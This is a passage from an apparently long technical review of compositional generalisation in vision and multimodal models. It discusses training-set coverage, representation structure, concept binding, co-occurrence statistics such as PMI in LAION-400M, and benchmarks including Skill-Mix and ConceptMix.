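Position was the exception. When Sethi and colleagues asked for objects one grid step further right than any in training, accuracy on size fell from 99.7% to 8.9%, even though the requested sizes had appeared in training. In a model with four skills, the same shift lowered accuracy to 79.5% on size and 32.0% on shape, and most of the pictures contained a malformed object that matched no shape. A benchmark that scored only shape would have recorded these errors as failures to draw squares or triangles, although the new position caused them.

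The random seed also matters more outside the training range. Ten models trained on arrows between 45° and 315° performed almost identically on familiar angles, with an average error of about 0.3°. On the remaining angles, their accuracy ranged from 32% to 100%, so good results in training did not indicate which models would extrapolate.

### More pictures or more combinations?

Coverage matters for recognising images as well. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained ResNet-50 networks to name two properties of a picture, such as a digit and its colour. Each property had n possible values, and each value appeared in k training combinations, so coverage was k/n. With n = 3 and k = 2, the networks got nearly everything right on familiar combinations, but their accuracy on digits fell by around 78% on new ones. In every dataset,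 accuracy on at least one property fell much less, by between 3% and 17%.

Even with four times as many pictures, accuracy on new combinations was still 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones. However, these runs used k = 1. If every 3 is red and every 7 is blue, a network can name the digit from the colour alone, and adding more red 3s would not correct this. The fixed-total experiment in the Visual Generative Lab is better evidence that variety matters more than volume, because at some coverage levels its training pictures separate the two factors.

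Uselis and colleagues found that accuracy on new combinations rose with coverage. It was roughly at chance below 10% coverage, between 60% and 80% at moderate coverage, and above 90% on most datasets once coverage passed 75%. These are best-case figures because the researchers chose the saved version of each network that did best on the test itself, the kind of leak Keysers and colleagues warned about.

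Pictures with several objects are harder. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, used ten-by-ten grids of combinations, such as the colour of a sphere paired with the colour of a cube in the same scene. They held out whole diagonals of the grid, so that every value lost the same number of partners, and kept the total number of pictures about the same. Success on new combinations collapsed as they held out more diagonals, up to eight of the ten. Matching colours to objects held up best, then counting, then spatial relations.

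### The choice of combinations and sudden success

Coverage does not measure which combinations are in training, and an early experiment found that this can matter a lot. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained small diffusion models on shapes that were circles or triangles, red or blue, and large or small. One training set had large red circles and three combinations that each changed one property: large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. The model eventually drew the four missing combinations.

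Another training set replaced small red circles with small blue triangles. It still covered four of the eight combinations, but the only small objects were now triangles, and the model drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Further training on missing combinations did not fix this, and some of it overwrote what the model had already learned.

Sethi and colleagues found a smaller effect. They drew five random halves of the grid of four shapes and eight colours, and accuracy was 100% for four of them and 87.5% for the other. A random half of 32 combinations is unlikely to be as lopsided as Okawa's second training set, so the results are compatible.

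Higher coverage can even be worse when examples are scarce. With a limited number of demonstrations, *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* reports better results from a structured subset of the tasks than from spreading the demonstrations over all of them. In the Visual Generative Lab's fixed-total experiment, each combination had at least 208 pictures, so examples were never that scarce.

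Okawa and colleagues also followed their models during training. Combinations that differed from a familiar one in a single property came first. Small blue triangles, which differed from every training combination in at least two, came much later and rather suddenly. Their explanation is that joint success requires all the skills at once. Suppose a model has a chance p of learning each of n skills at every step and never forgets one. The chance that it has them all after t steps is

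$$P = \left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

If each of three skills has a 50% chance of being in place, the chance that all three are is 12.5%. If each has a 90% chance, the joint chance is 73%. Joint success therefore becomes almost six times as likely when the chance for each skill less than doubles.

The score rose suddenly partly because it was the product of three classifiers' probabilities. Their average rose more smoothly. But the model also learned to change the colour much later than the shape or size, which delayed success on every request that needed all three changes. The average would have hidden this delay. In a check on photographs of faces, the order was partly the same, but the model learned one combination earlier than expected.

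### Does composition need a particular kind of representation?

Why would a network need to see most of a grid before it could fill in the rest? One explanation concerns the vectors that it uses to represent images. Suppose the vector for a picture is the sum of one vector for its colour and another for its shape. The vector for an unseen blue ball then follows from three familiar ones:

$$z_{\text{blue ball}} = z_{\text{blue cube}} + z_{\text{red ball}} - z_{\text{red cube}}$$

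Uselis and colleagues proved in their 2025 paper that if a network has this additive structure, and its colour and shape vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to train a simple classifier that gets all the others right. For ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 pairs out of 100. The proof assumes that the vectors for unseen combinations are already additive. In the networks they trained, the structure became strong only when training covered more than about 75% of the combinations. The result is a reason to want additive vectors, but it does not show that a network can learn them from 20 pairs.

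A later paper makes the stronger claim that composition cannot work without this structure. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, start from three premises about a classifier that reads an image encoder's vectors:

- Divisibility: for every combination, there is some vector that the classifier would label with exactly those values.
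- Transferability: after training on any acceptable set of combinations, the classifier gets every combination right.
- Stability: classifiers trained on different acceptable sets give the same probabilities for every picture.

The proof covers factors with two values each, a fixed encoder, and a linear classifier trained by gradient descent. The acceptable training sets are either all sets with one more than half of the combinations, or small sets like Okawa's first, which have a starting combination and, for each factor, one combination that differs only in that factor. Gradient descent tends toward the boundary with the widest margin between, say, red and blue. Given stability, every training example is the same distance from that boundary, so changing a cube to a ball cannot move a picture toward red or blue. A picture's vector is therefore the sum of a vector for each of its factor values,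 and the direction for a change of shape is at right angles to the direction for a change of colour.

The word "requires" in the title is accurate only for perfect generalisation. A classifier that gets 95% of new combinations right violates transferability, so the proof does not apply to it. The paper acknowledges that exact stability is also an idealisation. Real encoders usually train once on one dataset.

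The evidence from existing models comes from measurement and is not covered by the proof. In CLIP and two similar families, SigLIP and DINO, sums of separate vectors accounted for 40% to 60% of the variation in the relevant part of the representation, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Encoders with more additive vectors also did better on new combinations, but better training could improve both.

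Additive vectors also cannot represent binding, meaning which properties belong to which object. If a scene's vector is the sum of its properties, a red cube and a blue ball have the same vector as a blue cube and a red ball. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) studied this in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* They trained pairs of encoders in the same way as CLIP, on scenes with up to two objects. The scenes were lists of symbols rather than images, which ruled out errors in visual recognition. Every object in the test scenes had a combination of properties that was absent from training, and the researchers created the wrong options by swapping properties between the objects.

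The encoders learned to recognise individual properties at fairly low coverage, but binding them required about 50% coverage with 400 possible objects and about 30% with 2,500 or more. In the largest setting, with 125,000 objects, raising coverage from 30% to 40% raised binding accuracy from below chance to nearly perfect. The required share of combinations fell as the number of possible objects grew, but the required number rose from about 200 to tens of thousands.

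Formulas that both added and multiplied property vectors predicted the successful encoders' representations of new objects much better than formulas that only added them. Across about 500 trained models, those that fitted such a formula well also tended to generalise well. This is compatible with the proof about additive vectors, because the proof treats each picture as one list of values and leaves out which property belongs to which object. When the same researchers applied the multiplicative formula to the original CLIP, it recovered the individual properties, but its accuracy on objects was close to zero.

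### Do the results carry over to large models?

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, came closer to realistic conditions by training CLIP models from scratch on ordinary photographs and other kinds of pictures, such as paintings and clip art. Their combinations pair a kind of object with a style. The test used sketches of certain objects, and the models had to choose among all the objects in the dataset:

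| Training data | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of some other objects among the options | 28.1% |
| The same, but with sketches of objects outside the options | 36.9% |
| Other styles, plus sketches that include the tested objects | 44.3% |

Variety helped here too, but adding sketches of some of the possible answers slightly lowered the score. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the models learned a shortcut, which was to treat any sketch as one of the objects they had already seen as sketches. Sketches of unrelated objects taught the style without encouraging this shortcut. So even with real images, more coverage may not always help.

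A score on unseen combinations is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the training grid. Sixty percent could be impressive for a model trained on each shape in two colours but poor for one trained on each shape in six. A test report should give at least the number of values of each factor, the number of combinations per value, the total number of examples and the rule for choosing what to hold out. With three or more factors, it should also give a measure such as the similarity index c.

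New combinations probably help large models more than repeats of old ones, since this holds for image generators, classifiers and CLIP-style encoders. The coverage thresholds, however, probably don't carry over to large models. Web data cover only a small part of the possible combinations. According to the 2025 paper by Uselis and colleagues, most pairs of nouns and adjectives never occur in LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million captioned images. If every model needed 75% coverage, web-trained models would hardly ever combine anything new. But the binding experiments suggest that the required share falls as the number of possible combinations grows, and a common adjective on the web appears in far more combinations than any colour in these small grids.

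Language may make the problem harder. When Sethi and colleagues replaced the numbers in their requests with sentences encoded by CLIP, accuracy on sizes between those seen in training fell from 96.8% to 13.3%. This was a single run, but it is relevant to image generators because most people who use them have to describe what they want in words.

A pretrained model may already have seen the pairs held out from fine-tuning. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, Pearson, Wray and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on some pairs from a grid of four shapes and eight colours and tested it on the rest. Before any fine-tuning, CLIP already chose the right label for 87.4% of the test images with held-out pairs. It had probably seen many of these pairs in its original training data.

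## How can anyone tell whether a web-trained model has already seen a combination?

Pretraining can inflate a model's score on combinations missing only from its fine-tuning data. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022) measured this effect using COGS, a text-only test in which a model turns sentences into logical formulas. In the COGS training data, "hedgehog" occurs only in the subject of a sentence, as in "The hedgehog saw the cat". In the test sentences, it is the object, as in "Emma liked the hedgehog". They tested T5, which was pretrained on a trillion tokens of web text that almost certainly contained "hedgehog" in both positions. Kim and colleagues replaced such words with invented ones like "bahufowu", after checking that the web text did not contain them. T5-base's accuracy fell from 83% to between 64% and 69%.

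The fall does not prove that T5 had been recalling the held-out combinations. Kim and colleagues also tested the invented words in familiar positions, with "bahufowu" as a subject again, and T5 got only 70% to 78% right, compared with 74% to 80% on the corresponding items with new positions. The new position therefore caused no further loss. Pretraining had probably given T5 a good grasp of the word "hedgehog" in general.

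In a second experiment, they gave each of these words a new entry in T5's vocabulary that started as random numbers. T5 then scored 79% in familiar positions and 37% in new ones, which does look like a failure to combine. Pretraining even hurt performance here, since a smaller T5 scored 28% overall with full pretraining and 75% with none. However, models usually receive new words as strings of familiar letters, so the first experiment is a better guide to ordinary use.

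Researchers can search the training data for the combination, using real words instead of invented ones. This only works for models whose training data are public, which excludes most commercial models.

### Searching captions and images

A common choice is LAION-400M, the public dataset of 400 million captioned web images from the previous section. Other researchers have trained their own CLIP models on it, because the data behind the original CLIP are secret.

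Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, developed a search method that others have since reused. It starts from the test, because listing everything in 400 million images would be hopeless. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, mostly names of objects, and then did the following:

1. A program reduces the words in every caption to their dictionary forms, so that "dogs" becomes "dog", and builds an index from each word to the captions that contain it. For a concept of several words, it keeps the captions that contain all of them.
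2. An image-tagging model called RAM++ marks which of the concepts each image shows.
3. An image-caption pair counts as an occurrence of a concept only if both searches found it.

The third step matters because captions often don't match their images. In YFCC-15M, a dataset of photographs from Flickr, the caption and image shared no concept in 36% of pairs. In LAION-400M, this was true of 5% of pairs, probably because its makers had already discarded pairs that CLIP scored as a poor match.

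Counting combinations takes one more step. For a test item x that contains the objects $o_1, \dots, o_n$, and a training corpus D, the number of joint occurrences is

$$f_{\cap,D}(x) = \left|\{d \in D : o \in d \text{ for every } o \in x\}\right|$$

An item counts as a new combination if no training sample contains all of its objects together and each object occurs at least once by itself. For example, a photograph of a dog, a surfboard and an umbrella qualifies if no training sample contains all three, even if thousands of samples show each pair. With pairs that common, it would be the easier kind of test, with a high similarity index c.

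An earlier benchmark, *CREPE* (Ma, Hong and colleagues, 2023), avoids this problem by using a parser to extract objects, attributes and relations from the training captions. A test caption counts as unseen if at least one of its pairings is missing from the training captions, either an attribute with an object ("purple couch") or two objects in a relation ("hat on the man"). Models had to pick the right caption for an image from a set that included close but wrong alternatives. Their success rate dropped by up to 9% when the captions contained unseen pairings.

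However, CREPE gives "hat on the man" as an example of a combination that LAION-400M does not contain. The dataset's 400 million captions very likely mention a man with a hat on, but they probably say "man wearing a hat" or "man in a hat", which the parser records as different relations. When Ma and colleagues checked the parser by hand on 20 LAION captions, it had found 61% of the objects, 36% of the attributes and 40% of the combinations of two objects and a relation. It did better on the tidier captions of YFCC-15M, finding 93% of the objects and 81% of these combinations.

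A rough calculation shows how often such misses make a pair look unseen. If a search finds each object in a caption 61% of the time, independently of the others, it finds both objects of a pair 37% of the time. A pair that occurs once in the corpus then has a 63% chance of looking unseen. The chance falls to 10% for a pair that occurs five times and 1% for a pair that occurs ten times.

Real misses are correlated, which makes the problem worse. A search for "sofa" misses every caption that says "couch". The image tagger in the method of Udandarao and colleagues can allow for synonyms, because it works from a description of each concept. But the third step still requires the caption to contain the right word, so that advantage is lost. Objects that the tagger overlooks are also missing from the counts.

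These errors mostly make the difference between seen and unseen combinations look smaller. An item that the search wrongly labels unseen is familiar, so it should be easier than a truly new one. Ma and colleagues point out that this would make their unseen set easier and shrink the drop in performance they found. Missed words are therefore a fairly weak objection to a study that finds a difference, but a stronger one to a study that finds none, since poor labels could have hidden it.

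### How often should two words meet by chance?

A count of how often two things occur together is hard to interpret without knowing how common each one is. Suppose one word occurs in 1% of 400 million captions and another in 0.1%. If the two were unrelated, about 4,000 captions (0.001%) would contain both. If only 40 do, the pair is rare even though both words are common.

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, expresses this as a single number:

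$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here p(a) is the share of captions that contain the word a, and p(a,b) is the share that contain both words. For the pair above, p(a,b) is 40 out of 400 million, or 0.0000001, and p(a)p(b) is 0.00001. The ratio is 0.01, and its natural logarithm, the PMI, is about −4.6. The PMI is 0 when two words appear together exactly as often as expected by chance, and positive when they appear together more often than that.

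PMI measures how rare a pair is relative to chance, so a pair with a low PMI may still appear in the captions. The pair with a PMI of −4.6 occurred 40 times. Conversely, two words that each occur in 10,000 of the 400 million captions should appear together 0.25 times by chance, so a count of zero does not mean the combination is unusual.

Dividing by the frequencies of the single words is meant to account for their own large effect on performance. Udandarao and colleagues tested 34 models and found that performance on a concept rose by a roughly constant amount each time its frequency in the training data grew by a fixed factor. The pattern persisted after they removed the 50 million training samples most similar to the tests, so near copies of the test images do not explain it. If rare combinations tend to contain rare objects, a model could fail on them only because it has not learned to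 recognize the objects.

### Unseen combinations of objects

In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025), Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues used the search to test whether CLIP models can handle objects they have never seen together. They tested models trained on five public datasets, including LAION-400M, and made a separate test set for each training dataset from two standard collections of captioned photographs, Flickr-1K and COCO-5K. Given a caption, a model succeeded if it ranked the matching photograph among its top ten choices from the whole collection. They also tested the reverse, from photograph to caption.

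When the queries were captions, 17% to 44% of the items were new combinations, and the models did about as well on them as on familiar ones. They did slightly worse on new combinations when the queries were photographs, but still did well. Wiedemer and colleagues plot these results but don't give a number for the difference.

They also found that the frequencies of the separate objects predicted success on new combinations. As a measure they took the geometric mean,

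$$f_{avg}(x) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} f(o_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

For two objects that occur 1,000,000 times and 100 times, the geometric mean is 10,000, while the ordinary average is about 500,000. A single rare object therefore lowers the value a lot. This choice rests on the assumption that the model recognises each object independently, so that the chances of success multiply, as in Okawa and colleagues' explanation of joint success. The pattern also held for a dataset of 30 million generated images, which contained fewer of the test combinations. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns to recognise objects separately even though they appear in groups during training, and they advise developers to balance how often each object occurs.

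There is good evidence that models recognize the objects separately, but the test is lenient. If only one photograph in the collection has a dog, a surfboard and an umbrella, a model can find it by detecting those three objects, however they are arranged. With ten guesses, it may find the photograph even if it misses the umbrella.

The labels are also doubtful. When photographs were the queries, between 89% and 98% of the items counted as new combinations, which Wiedemer and colleagues attribute to background objects that captions often leave out. A kitchen photograph with ten recognisable objects counts as familiar only if some training sample has all ten in both its image and its caption, even though the model may well have seen every one of the 45 possible pairs. Most of the items counted as new are probably ordinary pictures of many objects. Wiedemer and colleagues suggest looking at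 pairs as well. Because of this problem and the missed words, the small difference between familiar and new combinations could be partly an effect of the labelling.

### Rare pairs of objects

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, chose stranger combinations. They calculated PMI for pairs drawn from 21,718 words that each occur more than 10,000 times in LAION-400M's captions. They then selected 200,000 pairs in which only one word names a category in ImageNet, a standard set of 1,000 image classes. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, and the image generator Flux.1-dev made an image from each caption. One caption describes a marksman with a vintage rifle that has a blueberry muffin on its stock.

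"Muffin" and "rifle" meet in the captions about 2% as often as chance predicts. (Qu and Xie print the PMI of this pair as −23.0, but they divide the counts by the number of distinct words instead of the number of captions, which lowers every value by about 19. On the scale used above it is roughly −3.9.)

A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M had to name the ImageNet object in each picture. Its accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of pictures with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. When Qu and Xie averaged the PMI over all the pairs of words in the caption, the gap was 18 points. The gap was only slightly smaller for larger models, falling from 14.8 points for the smallest of four CLIP models to 13.4 for the largest.

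Rare objects are an unlikely explanation. Qu and Xie add one to every joint count to handle pairs that never appear together, so a pair can reach a PMI of −4.6 only if the two words would be expected to appear together by chance in at least 100 captions. That requires common words, such as two that each occur in 200,000 captions. The pictures with the lowest PMI therefore show things that CLIP has seen many times.

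The image generator is a more serious worry. Flux.1-dev also learned from a particular set of images, and it may draw a rifle badly when there is a muffin on it. CLIP's mistake could then be due to a poor picture. Qu and Xie thought the pictures looked realistic, but they list this possibility as a limitation. Their second experiment is a useful check because the generator drew only one object at a time, on a white background. They pasted these objects into real ImageNet photographs, at no more than 10% of the original image size, and CLIP had to name the main object. Each class received pasted objects from across the range of PMI, so differences between classes cannot easily explain the results. The accuracy gap between high and low PMI was still 10 points. Bad drawings may have contributed to the 14-point gap in the first experiment, but they are probably not the main cause.

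The gap between high-PMI and low-PMI pictures is harder to interpret. A breakfast table makes a banana more likely, and a model that uses this cue will do better on high-PMI pictures even if it handles new combinations well. Pictures of the banana alone would give a baseline for measuring how much the familiar setting helps and how much the strange one hurts. In the pasted photographs, the low-PMI objects are also likely to be common things that CLIP recognises strongly, which could make them more distracting.

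Missed synonyms make word counts too low, but words with more than one meaning can make them too high. Qu and Xie match each ImageNet class to the last word of its name, so their count for a music speaker is a count of "speaker", which includes people who give talks. "Butter" and "speaker" may therefore rarely appear together for reasons that have little to do with loudspeakers.

Fine-tuning CLIP on photographs with pasted objects reduced the gap from 10 points to 1 on other photographs of the same kind. But in the 2025 version of the paper, it made hardly any difference on the generated pictures compared with fine-tuning on unedited photographs. CLIP may have learned only to ignore small pasted objects. Qu and Xie still call the fine-tuning a promising strategy in *Worse Together*, a 2026 version of the paper.

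### From CLIP to a model that answers questions

Qu and Xie also looked for the effect in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023 that uses CLIP's image encoder. They trained a version with an encoder pretrained on LAION-400M. For each test question, they averaged the PMI over all pairs of words in the question and the correct answer. For the question "Who is wearing glasses?" with the answer "woman", the words are "wear", "glasses" and "woman".

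| Questions | Gap in accuracy between high and low PMI | Reported correlation |
|---|---|---|
| TextVQA, about text in images | 15 points | 0.70 |
| VQAv2, open-ended | 15 points | 0.62 |
| VQAv2, yes or no | 4 points | 0.80 |

The public version of LLaVA, which uses OpenAI's CLIP, had gaps of 10 points on TextVQA and 13 on open-ended VQAv2, although the counts still came from LAION-400M.

These results are weaker evidence about composition than the CLIP results. Because the PMI includes the correct answer, a high value often means that the answer is the usual one, which a language model can guess without the image. LLaVA was also more likely to say "yes" when the words in the question often occur together, and this bias raises its score on questions where "yes" is correct. The gaps would be stronger evidence if Qu and Xie had subtracted LLaVA's scores without the image.

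### What a correlation of 0.97 means

Qu and Xie report a correlation of 0.97 between PMI and CLIP's accuracy on the generated pictures. Despite this high correlation, PMI does not nearly determine whether CLIP gets a picture right, as the 14-point gap shows.

CLIP's answer on each picture can be scored as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. When accuracy is near 50%, these scores have a standard deviation of about 0.5. If accuracy rises steadily with PMI, by 14 points in total, the variation PMI accounts for has a standard deviation of at most 0.07. The correlation between PMI and the scores on single pictures can then be at most 0.07/0.5, or 0.14.

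So the 0.97 must describe averages over groups of pictures with similar PMI, although Qu and Xie mention no grouping. Averaging reduces the noise from single pictures. The accuracy of a group of 10,000 has a standard error of only about half a point, so 20 such groups would lie close to a smooth curve even if the rise were small. The correlation measures how regular the trend is, so the size of the effect has to be read from the gap. The correlations for LLaVA must also come from averages. For the yes-or-no questions, a correlation of 0.80 goes with a gap of just 4 points.

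Udandarao and colleagues report that they averaged performance within bins before calculating correlations. Wiedemer and colleagues instead fitted a logistic regression to the individual test items, predicting the chance of success from the frequency of the objects. All of their fits were statistically significant at the 1% level, but even a modest effect can reach that level when there are many test items.

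### Unseen bindings

Unlike these two studies, *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* (Peng, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tests binding. It counts each pairing of a property with an object, such as "red" with "cube", as one binding. On synthetic data, it compares accuracy on test items whose bindings were all seen, partly unseen or all unseen. Accuracy fell at each step for all nine CLIP image encoders tested.

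Peng and colleagues then examined existing benchmarks. In one part of ARO, a model sees a photograph and has to choose between a correct caption, such as "the grey elephant and the green tree", and one with the properties swapped, such as "the green elephant and the grey tree". Swapping tends to produce odd bindings. They looked for the bindings in COCO, a collection of captioned photographs that researchers often use to fine-tune CLIP for this kind of task. The correct captions overlapped with COCO's bindings in 79.8% of cases and the wrong ones in 41.8%.

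This is enough to give a useful shortcut. Imagine a rule that never looks at the photograph, chooses the caption that overlaps with COCO, and guesses if both or neither do. Treating overlap as a simple yes or no for each caption, its expected accuracy is

$$0.5 + \frac{0.798 - 0.418}{2} = 0.69$$

or 69%, where pure guessing gives 50%. A model that learned from COCO which bindings are normal could therefore improve its score without getting any better at binding. ARO has other flaws too, but this one bears directly on exposure.

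The shortcut disappears when either all or none of an item's bindings overlap with COCO. Peng and colleagues found that the models' ranking changed when they used only those items. Only 1.2% of ARO items have no overlap, so the benchmark barely tests unseen bindings. Accuracy was also lower on unseen bindings than on seen ones in two other benchmarks, BiVLC and VisMin, though those results were noisier.

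*Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) suggests how much familiarity with a benchmark's images might raise scores. The best CLIP variants in its comparison were all fine-tuned on COCO, and they average 56% to 58% on a set of compositional benchmarks, against 52% for the original CLIP. Several of these benchmarks take their images from COCO or from Visual Genome, another collection of labelled photographs. Fine-tuning on larger web datasets did not consistently help more. Familiarity with COCO would explain these results, but so would COCO's better captions, and the comparison cannot separate the two.

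COCO is a poor proxy for everything a CLIP model has seen. It has somewhat over 100,000 photographs, while the original CLIP trained on 400 million, so a binding that is absent from COCO may have occurred thousands of times in pretraining. "Unseen" therefore means "not in the fine-tuning data", and for a model without that fine-tuning it means little more than "uncommon". As with missed words, this probably makes the unseen items easier than they should be, so the true drop could be larger. The 1.2% figure could also be too high, because some of those bindings are probably familiar from pretraining.

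### Why the three studies differ

| Study | Task | What counts as unfamiliar | Images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiedemer and colleagues | Match captions and photographs | The objects never all occur together in the model's training data | Mostly ordinary photographs | Little difference |
| Qu and Xie | Name one object | Two words meet much less often than chance predicts | Generated pictures and edited photographs | 14 and 10 points |
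| Peng and colleagues | Choose between captions with swapped properties | The bindings do not occur in COCO, for the existing benchmarks | Synthetic data and existing benchmarks | Accuracy falls from seen to unseen |

The different tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Finding a photograph of a dog and a surfboard requires the model to notice both. Choosing between the two elephant captions requires binding, because both use the same words. In *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2022), CLIP did well with single phrases such as "red cube", but the models were close to chance when the task required binding. The small encoders that Uselis and colleagues trained on symbolic scenes likewise needed less coverage to recognise properties in new objects than they did for binding. Wiedemer and colleagues expect their results to extend to single objects with attributes, but not necessarily to binding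 with several objects.

Wiedemer's results seem to differ from those of Qu and Xie mainly because of the choice of combinations. The tasks do not explain the difference, since neither requires binding. The photographs in COCO and Flickr show things that people came across together. A combination of five ordinary objects can have a count of zero just because there are five of them, even if every pair in it has a PMI near or above zero. A muffin on a rifle, by contrast, is an unusual pair. CLIP could do well on new combinations of common pairs and badly on unusual pairs without any contradiction. Calculating the PMI of each pair in Wiedemer's unseen items would test this. If accuracy fell for the items that contain a low-PMI pair, the two sets of results would be consistent.

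A combination is new to a model like LLaVA only if it is absent from every dataset used to train the model and its components. Even a perfect search of LAION-400M would cover only the image encoder's training data. The language model was trained separately on text, where "muffin" and "rifle" may appear together more often than they do in captions, and LLaVA was then trained on questions and answers about images.

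## What can be tested when the training data are secret?

The searches in the previous section need public training data, and the developers of most leading models keep theirs secret. If such a model correctly describes a picture of a glass horse in front of a purple skyscraper, nobody outside the company can show that its training data contained no such picture. Outsiders can still draw test items from a set so large that most of the items drawn are probably new, make items that did not exist when training ended, or look for signs that a model has memorised a particular test. These methods rule out different things, but none proves that a given combination is new.

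### More combinations than a corpus could hold

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) applies random sampling to text. It lists 101 skills, including metaphor, the red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts from the question) and modus ponens (arguing from "if P then Q" and P to Q), and 100 topics, such as sewing and duelling. A program picks k skills and one topic at random, and the model has to use all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences about the topic. GPT-4 grades the answers, and a model gets full marks if at least one of its three attempts has no faults.

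To argue that GPT-4 was not just recalling text, they compare the number of combinations it can handle with the number that the training data could contain:

1. With N skills and T topics there are $\binom{N}{k}T$ combinations. Yu and colleagues removed the 17 most common skills, which left 84. With five skills at a time and 100 topics, that makes about 3.1 billion combinations.
2. The test is a random sample of these, so the success rate $\alpha_k$ on the test is an estimate for all of them. GPT-4 got full marks on 12%, which corresponds to about 370 million combinations.
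3. Suppose a short passage contains a given skill with average probability $p_s$ and a given topic with average probability $p_t$, all independently. A corpus of L sentences then has at most about $p_s^k\,p_t\binom{N}{k}TL$ passages that contain k of the skills and one of the topics. For k = 5 this comes to 210 million.
4. Even if all those passages had different combinations and GPT-4 could recall every one, they would account for only 210 million of the 370 million successes. The rest must be new.

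In general, the share of successes that must be new is at least

$$1 - \frac{p_s^k\,p_t\,L}{\alpha_k}$$

The estimates come from RedPajama, a public collection of text. Based on GPT-4's judgments of random three-sentence passages, $p_s$ is estimated to be at most 0.0144 and $p_t$ at most 0.0022. L is at most 50 billion.

| Skills (k) | Combinations | GPT-4's full marks | Matching passages per combination | Successes that must be new |
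|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 193 million | 48% | 4.7 | None |
| 5 | 3.1 billion | 12% | 0.068 | 43% |
| 6 | 41 billion | 8% | 0.001 | 99% |

Yu and colleagues claim only that more than a third of the successes at k = 5 and most of those at k = 6 are new. But they call the result a guarantee, which seems too strong.

The bound for five skills disappears if the true number of matching passages is 1.8 times the estimate. It could easily be that high, because GPT-4's training data may well be larger than RedPajama, and its answers could have four sentences, while the passages had three. If each skill and topic is a third more common in four sentences than in three, the number of matches rises more than fivefold. The 12% is also based on few answers. Excluding every combination with a common skill should leave about 40 of the original 100, so the 12% probably represents four or five successes.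 With five out of 41, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 26%.

The bound for six skills can tolerate an error of a factor of about 80, although the 8% success rate there probably reflects just two or three successes. A bigger concern is that the bound assumes skills occur independently, when they may cluster in certain kinds of text. Differences in how common the skills are don't weaken the bound, because the formula gives its highest value when all are equally common. But suppose that in 1% of passages, such as advertisements and political arguments, every skill is five times as common as on average. Pairs of skills would then occur only 16% more often than independence predicts, but sets of six would occur about 157 times as often, which is more than the bound can tolerate. Yu and colleagues checked independence only for pairs, because larger sets would have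 needed too much computation.

None of this shows that GPT-4 was recalling text from its training data. To do that, it would have had to retrieve passages that it had probably seen only once, out of billions. The conclusion is therefore plausible, but the calculation does not prove it.

Grading is another weak point. Models sometimes named a skill without using it, for instance by comparing a duellist's second sword to "a red herring in a debate". When such mentions stopped earning points, GPT-4's score at k = 5 fell from 36% to 24%, and GPT-3.5-turbo's at k = 3 fell from 20% to 10%. The figures in the table already include this penalty. Scores also depend on the grader. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat got full marks on 28% of pairs of skills when GPT-4 graded it and on 90% when it graded itself. Yu and colleagues saw a similar but smaller bias in the GPT family, and GPT-4 graded its own answers here.

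Even if the full set is new, the training data contain smaller combinations of its parts. By the same estimates, any five of the six skills occur together in up to 31 passages across all topics, and any four occur with the chosen topic in up to five passages. A test item has seven parts, counting the topic, and shares about five of them with some training passage. Camposampiero and colleagues would call this a test with a high similarity index. Random sampling can make it unlikely that a model has seen the whole combination, but it does little to show whether the model could succeed without familiar smaller combinations.

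### Random combinations in pictures

*ConceptMix* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) is a counterpart for image generators. It has 96 concepts in eight categories: objects, colours, numbers, shapes, sizes, textures, styles and spatial relations. A program picks an object and k further concepts, and GPT-4o turns them into a prompt such as "a red table with a red metallic-textured necklace placed on its surface". GPT-4o then answers a yes-or-no question about each concept in the generated picture, which passes only if all k + 1 answers are yes.

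There are about 145 billion combinations for values of k up to 7. The project's web page, Princeton University's *A Compositional Benchmark for Evaluating Text-to-Image Models*, lists scores for eight generators from 2024 or earlier. *Correlation-Weighted Multi-Reward Optimization for Compositional Generation* (2026) adds a newer open model, Qwen-Image, and reports the average share of concepts it got right.

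| | k = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, all correct | 52% | 23% | 8% | 3% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| DALL-E 3, all correct | 83% | 61% | 50% | 27% | 17% | 11% | 8% |
| Qwen-Image, all correct | 82% | 66% | 51% | 38% | 34% | 22% | 17% |
| Qwen-Image, share of concepts correct | 91% | 86% | 84% | 82% | 82% | 79% | 79% |
| Qwen-Image, expected all correct if errors are independent | 82% | 64% | 50% | 37% | 30% | 19% | 16% |

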